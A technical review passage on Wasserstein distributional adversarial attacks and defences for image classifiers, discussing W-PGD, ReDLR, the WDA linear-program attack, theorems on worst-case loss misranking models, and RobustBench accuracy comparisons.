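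These are the first such guarantees for soft-ball costs. The focus is on costs that are zero up to a fixed radius and rise beyond it. Learning γ makes the problem only slightly harder statistically. If the cost outside the ball grows like the $q$th power of the excess distance, γ adds about as much complexity as $q$ extra parameters, and adding a linear term reduces this to about one. The bounds also don't depend on the budget, whereas an earlier bound for $W_p$ balls with $p>1$ grew without limit as the budget went to zero.

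The bound on the sampling error $D_n$ is far too large to be useful for deep networks, as with the certificate of Sinha and colleagues. In the hard-ball case, with $k$ parameters confined to a unit ball, the paper bounds $D_n$ by $24\sqrt{2L_\Theta Bk/n}$, where $L_\Theta$ limits how fast the loss changes with the parameters. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so even with $L_\Theta=B=1$, the bound is about 500 for a loss that never exceeds 1.

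Birrell and Shen also give the first guarantee for transport combined with reweighting, with an error that shrinks like $\sqrt{\log n/n}$. It applies only to classification and requires the transport cost between any two images to be finite, which rules out the hard ball. The theorem therefore doesn't cover ARMOR-TRADES and ARMOR-MART, which had the best AutoAttack results, because both use the hard ball.

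## Attacks and fine-tuning under a budget shared across the dataset

Bui and colleagues trained against an adversary with a shared budget, but tested their networks with attacks that treat each image separately. Bai and colleagues point out that, until 2023, papers normally used distributional adversaries to motivate their training methods and pointwise attacks to evaluate them. They proposed an attack constrained directly by a Wasserstein budget. It uses a first-order approximation that gives an explicit formula for the worst distribution in a small ball, with no penalty γ to tune.

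### How fast the worst-case loss grows

Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the worst expected loss over the $W_p$ ball of radius ε, so that $V(0)$ is the ordinary loss. For $p>1$, the theorem is

$$V(\varepsilon)=V(0)+\varepsilon\Upsilon+o(\varepsilon),\qquad \Upsilon=\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\,\|\nabla_x\ell(x,y;\theta)\|_*^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

where $o(\varepsilon)$ is an error that shrinks faster than ε. The norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ measures how fast the loss of one image can rise per unit of distance. Under $\ell_\infty$ this rate is the sum of the absolute derivatives, and under $\ell_2$ it is the ordinary length of the gradient.

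Υ is therefore an average of gradient norms over the dataset, and $p$ determines which kind of average. It is the plain mean at $p=\infty$ and the root mean square at $p=2$.

The formula follows from a small allocation problem. Write $g_i$ for the gradient norm of image $i$. Moving that image a short distance $d_i$ in its best direction raises its loss by about $g_id_i$, so the adversary has to solve

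$$\max_{d_1,\dots,d_n\ge0}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_id_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n d_i^{\,p}\le\varepsilon^p.$$

Hölder's inequality bounds the sum by εΥ, and the adversary reaches this bound with

$$d_i=\varepsilon\Big(\frac{g_i}{\Upsilon}\Big)^{q-1}.$$

For $p=2$ the exponent is 1, and each image moves in proportion to its gradient norm.

Take two images with gradient norms 3 and 1. Under $W_2$, $\Upsilon=\sqrt{(9+1)/2}\approx2.24$. The steeper image moves $3\varepsilon/2.24=1.34\varepsilon$ and the flatter one moves $0.45\varepsilon$. The squares of these distances are $1.8\varepsilon^2$ and $0.2\varepsilon^2$, so their mean is exactly $\varepsilon^2$. Other values of $p$ divide the budget differently:

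| $p$ | Υ | Move of the steeper image | Move of the flatter image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 2.00 | 1.00ε | 1.00ε |
| 3 | 2.12 | 1.19ε | 0.69ε |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.34ε | 0.45ε |
| 1.5 | 2.41 | 1.55ε | 0.17ε |

Sharing the budget under $W_2$ thus raises the loss 12% faster than a pointwise attack. In general, the ratio of the two rates is $\sqrt{1+v^2}$, where $v$ is the standard deviation of the gradient norms divided by their mean. If all images have the same gradient norm, sharing does not help the adversary raise the loss at first order. It may still affect accuracy, which depends on how far each image is from being misclassified.

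The theorem excludes $p=1$ because an adversary with that budget could move a tiny share of an image's probability mass very far while using little of the budget. The resulting increase in loss would depend on the loss at the distant point, and the gradient at the original image gives no information about that.

The conditions on the network are mild. The loss must change at a limited rate as the image changes, whereas Sinha and colleagues also require this of the gradient. Staib and Jegelka complain that no closed formula links the penalty γ to a desired budget, and the formula here provides an approximate link. With the squared distance as the cost, γ is the slope of $V$ with respect to $\varepsilon^2$, which for small budgets is about $\Upsilon/(2\varepsilon)$.

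How small the budget must be for the approximation to be accurate depends on the curvature of the loss. In the earlier one-dimensional case, with loss $z^2/2$ and a mean squared $z_0$ of 1, the worst-case loss is $(1+\varepsilon)^2/2$ and the approximation is $0.5+\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ these are 0.605 and 0.6, but at $\varepsilon = 1$ they are 2 and 1.5.

### From the formula to an attack

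One large step according to the formula would be crude for a neural network, so Bai and colleagues take many small ones. They call the attack W-PGD. In each round it does the following:

1. Compute the loss gradient at every altered test image, and from these gradients compute Υ.
2. Move each image by $\alpha\,(g_i/\Upsilon)^{q-1}$ in its steepest direction, where α is the step size. Under $\ell_\infty$ that direction is the sign of the gradient, and under $\ell_2$ it is the gradient scaled to length 1.
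3. Measure how far the whole set has moved from the original images. Rescale all the moves by a common factor to bring the set back to the ball, then clip the pixels to the valid range.

At $p=\infty$, the move in step 2 is PGD's signed step. At $p=2$ with Euclidean distances, W-PGD is ordinary $\ell_2$ PGD with radius $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ on the single image formed by joining all $n$ test images end to end. Just as $\ell_2$ PGD can concentrate its changes on a few pixels of an image, W-PGD can concentrate them on a few images in the dataset.

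In theory, step 3 requires an optimal transport solver to find the matching between original and altered images that minimizes the distance between them. That would be too slow, so the experiments pair each image with its own altered copy. The attack still stays within its budget, because the distance under any matching is at least the Wasserstein distance. The printed pseudocode rescales the moves even when the set is well inside the ball, where a projection should leave them unchanged, so it would stretch the first step to the full budget.

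A $W_2$ budget also puts no useful limit on how much any single image can change. With ε = 8/255, the adversary could leave three quarters of the images untouched and move the rest by 16/255. Accuracy under this attack therefore does not measure robustness to imperceptible changes unless ε is much smaller than is usual for pointwise attacks.

### Budget wasted on images already lost

The choice of loss matters much more when images share a budget than in a pointwise attack. In a pointwise attack, PGD can keep raising the loss of an image that the network already misclassifies without taking budget from other images. Under a shared budget, this leaves less perturbation for images that the attack could still make the network misclassify.

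Cross-entropy is particularly bad in this respect because, with two classes, its gradient is proportional to $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label. Suppose one image has $p_y=0.9$, another has $p_y=0.1$, and the two are otherwise equally sensitive. The $W_2$ rule moves the correctly classified image by 0.16ε and the misclassified one by 1.41ε. Since the budget is measured in squared distance, the misclassified image uses 99% of it.

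The difference of logits ratio (DLR), one of the losses in AutoAttack, has the same problem. With $z$ for the logits and $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge\dots$ for their sorted values, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(z,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{k\ne y}z_k}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

The denominator cancels the scale of the logits, so multiplying them by a constant doesn't weaken the attack. DLR lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image but has no upper limit for a misclassified one. For example, it is 25 when the logits are (5, 4.9, 4.8, 0) and the last class is correct. An attacker who maximizes the average DLR can therefore gain far more by making the top three logits of a misclassified image nearly equal than by causing a new image to be misclassified.

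Bai and colleagues therefore propose a rectified version, ReDLR, which is DLR for correctly classified images and 0 for all others:

$$\mathrm{ReDLR}(z,y)=\min\{\mathrm{DLR}(z,y),\,0\}.$$

Once an image is misclassified, its gradient vanishes, so later gradient steps change only the images that are still classified correctly. If the rescaling in step 3 moves a misclassified image back across the decision boundary, its gradient returns and later steps change it again.

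Suppose ε = 2.5 and the loss is equally steep for the four images at distances 1, 2, 3 and 6 from an error. Without rectification, each image moves 2.5, and only the two nearest are misclassified. With rectification, those two stop after moving 1 and 2, which leaves 20 of the shared 25 units for the others. The third image is then misclassified as well, and accuracy falls to 25%, the lowest this budget allows without splitting an image's weight.

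That outcome depends on the gradients. If the loss is 1.5 times as steep for the farthest image as for the rest, that image moves 1.5 times as far as the third one. The 20 units then run out when the third image has moved 2.48 and the farthest 3.72. Neither flips, and accuracy stays at 50%, although the budget is large enough to flip a third image. W-PGD allocates movement by the steepness of the loss, not by how far each image is from an error, so it can leave accuracy well above the true worst case.

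### RobustBench networks under a shared budget

The main experiment attacks the CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench with 50 steps of W-PGD and compares the average accuracy with the AutoAttack results from the leaderboard.

| Attack | Budget | $\ell_\infty$, ε = 8/255 | $\ell_2$, ε = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | pointwise | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| W-PGD, cross-entropy | $W_2$ | 61.32% | 74.62% |
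| W-PGD, DLR | $W_2$ | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| W-PGD, ReDLR | $W_2$ | 45.46% | 61.69% |

A $W_2$ adversary can copy any pointwise attack of the same radius, so the true accuracy in the last three rows can't exceed that in the first. The attack therefore failed with the losses that gave 61.32% and 79.00%. With ReDLR, accuracy was 12 points below AutoAttack for $\ell_\infty$ and 14 points below for $\ell_2$. The final version of the paper reports a similar drop on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

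The next table shows results for the original TRADES network, whose clean accuracy is 84.92%, at increasing $\ell_\infty$ budgets. For the two smaller budgets, the pointwise figures come from 50-step PGD with cross-entropy and DLR losses, because AutoAttack required too much computation.

| ε | Pointwise attack | $W_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 78.96% | 71.68% |
| 4/255 | 71.15% | 60.30% |
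| 8/255 | 53.08% | 40.05% |

At the smallest budget, sharing it across the dataset helped the attacker about as much as doubling ε. The $W_2$ attack at 2/255 left 71.68% accuracy, and the pointwise attack at 4/255 left 71.15%. At 4/255, sharing helped less than doubling ε.

The shortfall varies widely between networks, so the ranking changes. One network fell from 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack to 55.17% under the $W_2$ attack, while another fell only from 66.11% to 59.34%. At the other extreme, a third fell from 51.56% to 29.66%. RobustBench ranks are therefore an unreliable guide to robustness under a shared budget, at least as measured by W-PGD.

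An experiment by Bai and colleagues gives good evidence that W-PGD doesn't find the worst case. They took 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images and used the Carlini–Wagner attack to find a small change to each that flips its classification. The root mean square of those changes was 0.000711, so a $W_2$ budget of that size is enough to flip all 1,000. W-PGD with the same budget flipped 934. It took about 50 minutes, compared with 4.5 hours for the Carlini–Wagner attack, but it ran on a faster GPU.

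That test used a tiny budget, about 0.18/255, and the shortfall can be much larger at the usual budgets. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at 8/255 had 46.71% accuracy under W-PGD and 25.19% under a stronger attack with the same $W_2$ budget.

### Estimating accuracy without a full attack

A 50-step attack on a whole test set takes 1 to 12 hours on one GPU. Bai and colleagues also use the first-order result to estimate the accuracy in seconds.

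Let $A$ be the clean accuracy, $A_\varepsilon$ the accuracy under the worst distribution in the ball, and $C$ and $M$ the average loss on correctly classified and misclassified images. Then $V(0)=AC+(1-A)M$. If every newly flipped image raises its loss from about $C$ to about $M$, a given rise in the average loss can pay for only so many flips:

$$A-A_\varepsilon\ \le\ \frac{V(\varepsilon)-V(0)}{M-C}.$$

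Dividing by $A$ gives the form in the paper, which holds up to an error that shrinks faster than ε:

$$\frac{A_\varepsilon}{A}\ \ge\ \frac{M-V(\varepsilon)}{M-V(0)}.$$

For example, a network with 90% clean accuracy, $C=0.2$ and $M=2.2$ has $V(0)=0.4$. If $\varepsilon\Upsilon=0.3$, the worst-case loss is about 0.7. Each flip adds 2 units of loss, so at most 15% of the images can flip, and accuracy stays at 75% or more.

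The paper computes the bound by replacing $V(\varepsilon)$ with either $V(0)+\varepsilon\Upsilon$ or the average loss after one step of the attack, whichever gives the lower value. Accuracy after the one-step attack is an upper bound. Computing both bounds for 100 images took 0.49 seconds on a ResNet-18, compared with 175 seconds for AutoAttack. On a WRN-70-16, the times were 1.46 and 2,369 seconds.

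The weak point is the assumption that each flip raises the loss by $M-C$. A good attacker flips images that are close to the boundary and stops just beyond it, where the loss is usually far below $M$. If each flip in the example raised the loss by 0.5 instead of 2, the same total rise in loss would allow four times as many flips. The paper rules this out by assuming that no attack within the budget changes the distribution of correctly classified or of misclassified images by more than $o(\varepsilon)$. Taken literally, this assumption can't hold, because an attack that shifts every image by half the budget and flips none of them changes both distributions by about ε/2.

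Experiments are therefore needed to establish the value of the bounds. The table gives the ratio $A_\varepsilon/A$ for the early-stopped PGD network of Rice and colleagues under $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

| Attack | Lower bound | Measured | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, ε = 2/255 | 0.905 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| Pointwise, ε = 4/255 | 0.798 | 0.853 | 0.873 |
| $W_2$, ε = 1/255 | 0.805 | 0.959 | 0.975 |

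The bounds enclose the measured ratio quite tightly for small pointwise budgets. They are much less informative under $W_2$, even at a budget of 1/255, where the gap between the lower bound and the measured ratio ranged from 0.02 for one network to 0.20 for another. The ratio measured with W-PGD may be too high, so a lower bound that falls below it could still be invalid. A fair check would need a stronger attack.

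The method fails at the usual pointwise budget of 8/255, where its lower bound for some networks was above their accuracy under AutoAttack. The worst-case cross-entropy grows faster than linearly, as in the one-dimensional example, so the linear estimate of $V(\varepsilon)$ is too low and the bound is too high.

With ReDLR under $W_2$, the straight-line estimate instead makes the bound too pessimistic, because that loss can't rise above 0 and so its growth slows down. Bai and colleagues suggest comparing the one-step bound with one based on a five-step attack, and distrusting the one-step bound if the two differ much. This check is sensible but not a guarantee, because any attack that misses the worst case underestimates $V(\varepsilon)$ and so raises the computed bound.

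The paper also derives guarantees for unseen data, but for images they are as weak as Staib and Jegelka's, and for the same reason. The bound on the distance between the training sample and the true distribution shrinks only as $N^{-1/n}$ for $N$ images with $n$ pixel values. For CIFAR-10, with $N=50{,}000$ and $n=3072$, that factor is 0.996, and halving it would take $2^{3072}$ times as many images.

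### Fine-tuning against the shared budget

In 2023, Bai and colleagues described two ways to train with the first-order result but tested neither. The first adds εΥ to the training loss. Under $W_2$, this penalises the root mean square of the gradient norms, so it gives the most weight to images with the largest gradients. It requires second derivatives because Υ already contains a gradient. The second shifts each batch of images by a single step of the attack and trains on the result. Both methods need Υ for the whole training set and compute it once per epoch from the latest parameters.

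*Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) turns these ideas into a method for fine-tuning networks that already exist. It keeps the TRADES loss and replaces the pointwise adversary with a $W_2$ one:

$$\min_\theta\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_P\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+\beta\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[L(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x'))\big]\Big\}\quad\text{with}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi\|x-x'\|^2\le\varepsilon^2.$$

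Here π pairs each original image $x$ with its altered version $x'$. The extended Wasserstein problem of Bui and colleagues has the same form. Their method enforces the budget through a learned penalty, whereas this one allocates it with Υ.

Training processes one batch at a time, but the budget applies to the whole dataset. If every batch had the same budget, images could share it only with others in their batch. The method therefore estimates Υ from 10% of the data and gives each batch its own budget. The first-order rule implies that a batch with root-mean-square gradient $\Upsilon_B$ should get a budget of $\varepsilon\Upsilon_B/\Upsilon$. With the numbers from the two-image example, a batch with $\Upsilon_B=3$ would get 1.34ε and one with $\Upsilon_B=1$ would get 0.45ε.

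A 10% sample should be accurate enough. For CIFAR-10, it contains 5,000 images. Even if the squared gradient norms had a standard deviation three times their mean, the standard error of Υ would be only about 2%. A bigger risk is that the estimate goes out of date as the parameters change.

In TRADES, the stability term is at its minimum when $x'$ equals $x$, so its gradient with respect to $x'$ is zero there. The formula can therefore use steepness to guide the allocation only after the images have moved a little. Ordinary TRADES avoids the same problem by starting its attack from a slightly noisy copy of the image.

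The experiments fine-tune five pretrained networks from RobustBench for up to 20 epochs. For the original TRADES network, accuracy changed as follows at 8/255:

| Attack, 20 steps | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| W-PGD, $W_2$ budget | 42.99% | 50.53% | +7.54 |
| PGD, pointwise budget | 57.05% | 59.99% | +2.94 |

The gap between the two attacks narrowed from 14.1 points to 9.5. This is the result one would hope for, because training against a $W_2$ adversary places extra emphasis on the images most vulnerable to an attack with a shared budget.

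Three of the other networks, which had been pretrained with extra data, also gained accuracy under the $W_2$ attack but lost between 1.4 and 3.1 points under the pointwise one. According to the abstract, however, the extra training maintains the original level of pointwise robustness. The loss plausibly occurred because fine-tuning without the extra data undid some of its benefit. It may also reflect a real trade-off between the two kinds of robustness, of the sort Staib and Jegelka suspected.

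### How much of the gain is real

Fine-tuning raised the TRADES network's pointwise accuracy under 20-step PGD by 2.94 points, from 57.05%, but the paper did not test the fine-tuned networks with AutoAttack, which is stronger. Before fine-tuning, the network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.08%, so 20-step PGD overstated it by about 4 points, more than fine-tuning added. If fine-tuning changed how well 20-step PGD works, the gain could shrink or disappear under AutoAttack.

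The $W_2$ gain is larger, and a longer attack alone would probably not remove it. In the 2023 tests, 50 steps of W-PGD left the TRADES network with 40.05% accuracy, about 3 points less than after 20 steps. A more serious problem is that the method trains and tests with the same family of attacks. W-PGD allocates the budget by gradient norms, and training changes those norms. In the four-image example, making the loss 1.5 times as steep for the farthest image raised measured accuracy from 25% to 50%, although every image stayed as far from an error as before. Fine-tuning could likewise raise measured accuracy without making the network more robust. Le and colleagues found a 21-point gap between W-PGD and their own attack on a different network, which is large enough to make this plausible.

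The experiment also has no control for the extra training. The TRADES network dates from 2019, before Rice and colleagues published better training settings. Up to 20 more epochs with a new learning rate might have improved the network regardless of which adversary supplied the images. One hint of this is that pointwise accuracy rose even though the network was fine-tuned against an adversary that was not pointwise.

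The paper doesn't report results from training the same network for the same number of epochs with ordinary TRADES, so we can't tell how many of the 7.54 points come from sharing the budget. A convincing comparison would fine-tune two copies of the network on the same schedule, one against each adversary, then test both with AutoAttack and with a $W_2$ attack that wasn't used to train either copy.

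## Measuring accuracy under a distributional budget

W-PGD moves images to raise a loss, and accuracy falls only as a side effect. Le and colleagues (October 2025, substantially revised October 2026) count errors directly. They prove that a model's worst-case loss can be a very poor guide to its robust accuracy. Their attack searches for misclassified points near each image, then divides the shared budget among the images to cause as many errors as possible.

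### When the worst-case loss ranks models wrongly

If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, its worst-case average over the Wasserstein ball is the worst-case error rate, and robust accuracy is one minus that. Le and colleagues determine which other losses always put models in the same order, whatever the dataset, budget and models. The only ones that do have the form

$$\ell=a\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{error}]+b_y,\qquad a>0,$$

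which is a scaled error count plus an offset that depends only on the label. The offset does no harm because the adversary can't change labels, so it adds the same constant to every model's result.

The proof constructs a counterexample for every other kind of loss. Suppose the loss is 5 for a confident error, 1 for a hesitant error and 0 for a correct answer. A model that makes confident errors on 40% of the images has an average loss of 2, while a model that makes hesitant errors on 60% has a lower average loss, 0.6, although it is less accurate. Similar pairs of models exist when the loss varies among correct answers, or when an error has a higher loss for one label than for another.

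All of these examples work without an adversary. The paper proves the same equivalence for the average loss on unaltered data, and its proof for positive budgets places the images so far apart that the adversary can change almost nothing. The theorem therefore shows that a familiar defect of surrogate losses persists in the robust problem.

Another theorem shows that the worst-case loss can rank two models in the wrong order even when one has perfect robust accuracy and the other has almost none. A dataset and pair of models for which this happens exist for every positive budget, every $p$, and every loss whose smallest value on an incorrect prediction is no greater than its largest value on a correct one. Cross-entropy and DLR both meet this condition.

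With ten classes, for example, the low-confidence model gives the correct label a probability of 0.30 wherever the adversary moves the image, and splits the rest evenly among the nine wrong labels. Each wrong label gets about 0.078, so the model always predicts the correct one. The other model is confident on clean images, but the adversary can move 99% of the data to points where a wrong label is slightly more probable than the correct one.

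| Model | Probability of the correct label under attack | Worst-case cross-entropy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 0.30 everywhere | 1.20 | 100% |
| Confident but fragile | 0.49 on 99% of the data, 0.99 on the rest | 0.71 | 1% |

Here the fragile model would still have the lower loss if the adversary flipped every image. This can't happen with two classes, where the loss is at least $\ln2$ on an error and at most $\ln2$ on a correct answer, so the theorem guarantees only "almost none". The theorem's condition also holds for ReDLR, the loss that worked best in W-PGD, because ReDLR is 0 on an error and just below 0 on a barely correct answer.

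The models in the proofs are artificial functions that jump from one set of scores to another. For a more realistic test, Le and colleagues compared pretrained CIFAR-10 networks. In one pair, the network with the higher accuracy under attack also had the higher worst-case cross-entropy, at every $p$ they plotted. They also reproduced the extreme reversal, but only with single-image datasets. Reversals therefore occur between real networks, but it is unclear how often.

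The theorems show that a better maximiser of the worst-case loss is not a sufficient measure of robust accuracy. They don't show that training on cross-entropy fails, and most of the robust networks in use were trained this way.

### Finding points and spending the budget

The Wasserstein distributional attack (WDA) uses surrogate losses only to guide its search, and counts errors when it divides up the budget.

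The search stage looks for a misclassified point within 4ε of each image. Twelve bisection steps between the image and that point then narrow down where the label changes. Each step tests the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the change. Starting from a distance of 32/255, this locates the change to within 0.01/255. Any attack can supply the misclassified points. Le and colleagues tried their own search, W-PGD, the minimum-margin attack (MM), and APGD, the self-tuning version of PGD in AutoAttack.

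The allocation stage is a linear program. For image $i$, let $d_{ij}$ be the distance to candidate point $j$, and let $e_{ij}$ be 1 if the network misclassifies that point and 0 if not. The original image is also a candidate, at distance 0. The program chooses how much weight $w_{ij}$ to put on each candidate:

$$\max_{w\ge0}\ \sum_{i,j}w_{ij}e_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_jw_{ij}=\frac1n\ \text{ for each } i,\qquad\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,d_{ij}^{\,p}\le\varepsilon^p.$$

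We can solve this by sorting the images by distance to their nearest misclassified candidate, the only candidate that matters for each image, and flipping those with the shortest distances first. This order is optimal because every flip lowers accuracy by the same amount. When the remaining budget is too small to move a whole image, we move part of that image's weight and leave the rest in place.

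For the same four images at distances 1, 2, 3 and 6, with ε = 2.5, the shared budget under $W_2$ is 25 units. Flipping the nearest three leaves 11 units, enough to flip $11/36$, or 31%, of the fourth image's probability mass. Accuracy falls to 17.4%, compared with 25% when the adversary has to move images whole. Under $W_1$, the budget is 10 units and the first three flips use 6. The remaining 4 are enough to flip two thirds of the last image's mass, so accuracy falls to 8.3%.

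The duality formula confirms that no attack can improve on the $W_2$ result. Its bound on the error rate was 88.75% at a penalty of $\gamma=1/20$. At $\gamma=1/36$, where the gain from flipping the fourth image equals the penalty for doing so, the bound is 82.6%, the same error rate that this plan reaches.

Splitting has a visible effect here only because there are so few images. The best plan never needs to split more than one image, so splitting changes accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points on 10,000 test images. On real datasets, WDA does better by leaving alone the images that would take too large a perturbation to flip and moving the others just past the decision boundary.

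### Fixed weights and ReLU certificates in the first version

The 2025 version, which had no linear program, moved every image by up to κε, gave the altered copy a weight of 1/κ, and left the remaining weight on the original. The average distance is then at most ε, so the attack stays inside the $W_1$ ball.

This wastes much of the budget. With κ = 2, half of every image's weight stays where it was, so accuracy can't fall below half the clean accuracy. On the four images, the attack reaches the nearest three but flips only half the weight of each, leaving 62.5% accuracy, while a pointwise attack leaves 50%. This $W_1$ attack was also weaker than a pointwise one on CIFAR-100, where one WRN-28-10 kept 43.61% accuracy under it and 38.77% under AutoAttack. With the linear program and MM's candidates, that network's $W_1$ accuracy was 1.69%.

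The first version also gave certificates for ReLU networks. The idea follows from the duality formula at $p=1$. If the loss never rises by more than $L$ per unit of distance, the adversary gains nothing by moving any image when the penalty is $\gamma=L$, so the worst-case loss is at most the clean loss plus $L\varepsilon$.

The difficulty is finding a small $L$ that is still valid. A quick method multiplies together the norms of the layers, but it usually gives far too large a value. A ReLU network is piecewise linear: each pattern of active and inactive units defines a region where the logits are linear functions of the pixels (plus constants), and one can compute the slopes directly. For example, the function

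$$h(x)=\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-1)$$

has slope 1 between 0 and 1, and slope 0 everywhere else. Its two layers each have norm $\sqrt2$, so the product of norms gives $L=2$, twice the true value.

Le and colleagues used activation patterns to compute data-dependent constants in this way, and described the resulting bounds as exact for ReLU networks. For smooth activations such as GELU, they analysed how the slopes behave far from the data, because a $W_1$ adversary can move a small amount of probability mass very far. $L$ therefore has to cover steep regions even if no training image is near them. The 2026 version drops the certificates, which bound a loss. The misalignment theorems limit what one can infer from such a bound about which of two networks is more accurate.

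### Results on 18 networks

The revised paper attacks 18 networks from RobustBench: ten for CIFAR-10, four for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet. The next table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results at $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255. The AutoAttack column comes from the leaderboard and uses a pointwise budget, while the three columns after it use a $W_2$ budget.

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack | W-PGD, direct | WDA, W-PGD's points | WDA, new search |
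|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 58.72% | 46.35% | 42.57% |
| WRN-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 56.80% | 43.83% | 39.47% |
| WRN-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 55.57% | 42.80% | 38.32% |
| WRN-28-10, boundary training | 93.69% | 63.89% | 52.38% | 41.55% | 40.76% |
| ResNet-18 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 46.71% | 31.42% | 25.19% |
| PreActResNet-18, fast training | 83.34% | 43.21% | 37.87% | 21.48% | 13.00% |

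On the ResNet-18, about 15 of the 21.5 percentage points between direct W-PGD and the full attack came from reallocating the budget among points that W-PGD had found. Reallocation can't create new misclassified points, so W-PGD must have searched beyond its usual budget to find them. The linear program then brought the total back within ε.

Averaged over all 18 networks, accuracy was 38.3% under direct W-PGD and 27.4% under WDA with W-PGD's points. By dataset, the average fell from 45.6% to 33.6% on CIFAR-10, from 23.2% to 14.2% on CIFAR-100, and from 35.1% to 25.1% on ImageNet, where the budget was 4/255. The new search gave the lowest $W_2$ accuracy on every network, with an average of 29.5% on CIFAR-10. These averages include one ordinary CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy drops to zero under every attack. Without it, the CIFAR-10 averages are 50.6% under direct W-PGD, 37.4% under WDA with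 W-PGD's points, and 32.8% under the new search.

APGD with cross-entropy treats each image separately and wasn't designed for a shared budget, but its points combined with the linear program still beat direct W-PGD on all 17 adversarially trained networks. W-PGD's main weakness therefore seems to be that it allocates the budget by steepness.

The better attack also changes the order of the networks. The WRN-28-10 that Yuancheng Xu and colleagues trained with a method based on how the decision boundary moves ranks sixth of the ten CIFAR-10 networks under AutoAttack, fourth under direct W-PGD and second under WDA. It may rank higher under the last two because more of its images have large margins. A shared-budget test distinguishes an image whose nearest error is at 9/255 from one whose nearest error is at 30/255, while a pointwise test at 8/255 treats them the same.

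The new search is fairly fast on CIFAR-10. It took 4 minutes on the ResNet-18 and 73 minutes on the WRN-94-16, compared with 5 and 197 minutes for W-PGD's search. The reported times are the same for $p=1$, 2 and ∞, presumably because the search uses one set of points for all three. It compares less well on ImageNet, where it took 110 minutes on a Swin-L, a large vision transformer, while MM took 40.

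It isn't the best search for every budget either. Under $W_1$ it gave the lowest accuracy on all the CIFAR-10 networks, but MM or W-PGD found better points for several networks on the other datasets. At $p=\infty$, where the budget is pointwise, AutoAttack remains the strongest:

| Network | AutoAttack | WDA, MM's points | WDA, new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 73.82% | 76.05% |
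| WRN-82-8 | 71.59% | 71.72% | 74.04% |
| ResNet-18 | 55.54% | 56.01% | 58.54% |

The new search leaves accuracy 2 to 3 points higher than AutoAttack does, so it misses at least a tenth of the images that AutoAttack can flip within ε. If it misses a nearby error, the linear program either uses more of the budget than necessary on that image or leaves it unchanged, so the $W_2$ accuracies in the earlier table are probably still too high. Giving the linear program the points from every search at once would be an easy improvement, since extra candidates can never weaken the attack.

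### What a stronger attack means for earlier gains

On the nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy under direct W-PGD was 11.6 to 24.9 points higher than under the new attack. Because this gap varies by 13 points across the networks, W-PGD may rank them incorrectly or mismeasure improvements. Distributional fine-tuning raised the TRADES network's W-PGD accuracy by 7.54 points, which is less than that variation, so the whole gain could come from W-PGD being less effective against the fine-tuned network.

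The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fine-tuning result, because the nine networks differ in architecture and training data. The same network before and after 20 epochs of fine-tuning should vary less. WDA would still be a good check, because it allocates the budget differently from the attack used in the fine-tuning.

Nobody appears to have tested whether distributional training improves accuracy under a shared budget, although the tools to do so now exist. None of the 18 networks is identified as distributionally trained. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list at 8/255 includes TRADES and MART, but no network from ADT, ATENT, UDR, ARMOR or EB-JDAT. This gap matters especially for UDR and ARMOR, because their training adversaries share a budget but their reported gains are all under pointwise attacks.

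Results on the leaderboard show how much a weak attack can overestimate robustness. Feature scattering kept 68.8% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD but has 36.64% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. A network with a neural ODE block, which passes features through a differential equation, kept 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but adding attacks transferred from the network it was built on reduced this to 64.20%. The accuracy of another defence, k-winners-take-all, fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when evaluators added many restarts of the Square attack.

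Small shortcuts in evaluation can raise reported accuracy by as much as a new method does. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tests on a quarter of the CIFAR images and omits the FAB attack, and as a result reports accuracies about half a point above the leaderboard's. UDR improved the accuracy of TRADES by roughly the same amount on a WRN-34-10.

### The pointwise record on CIFAR-10

MeanSparse has the highest AutoAttack accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, at 75.28%. It adds an operator to a trained WRN-94-16 to suppress small variations of the network's features around their mean. However, the leaderboard ranks networks by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced, and an attack that computes gradients through a smoother substitute for the operator reduced MeanSparse's accuracy to 73.10%.

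The unmodified WRN-94-16, which Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million synthetic images, therefore ranks first at 73.71%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists 75.28% as the top figure because it uses the AutoAttack column. All 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel counts at this budget date from 2024 or earlier, so the record seems to have stood for about two years.

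Clean accuracy remains well below what ordinary training achieves. MeanSparse's 93.6% is 5.9 points below the accuracy of the best ordinary classifier. Across the models that Bunzel could match to an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture, clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on average.

The same WRN-94-16 has 42.57% accuracy under the $W_2$ attack and 28.53% under $W_1$. The leaderboard can still be correct, because its adversary can't do everything that an adversary with a shared budget can.

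### Visible changes and real attackers

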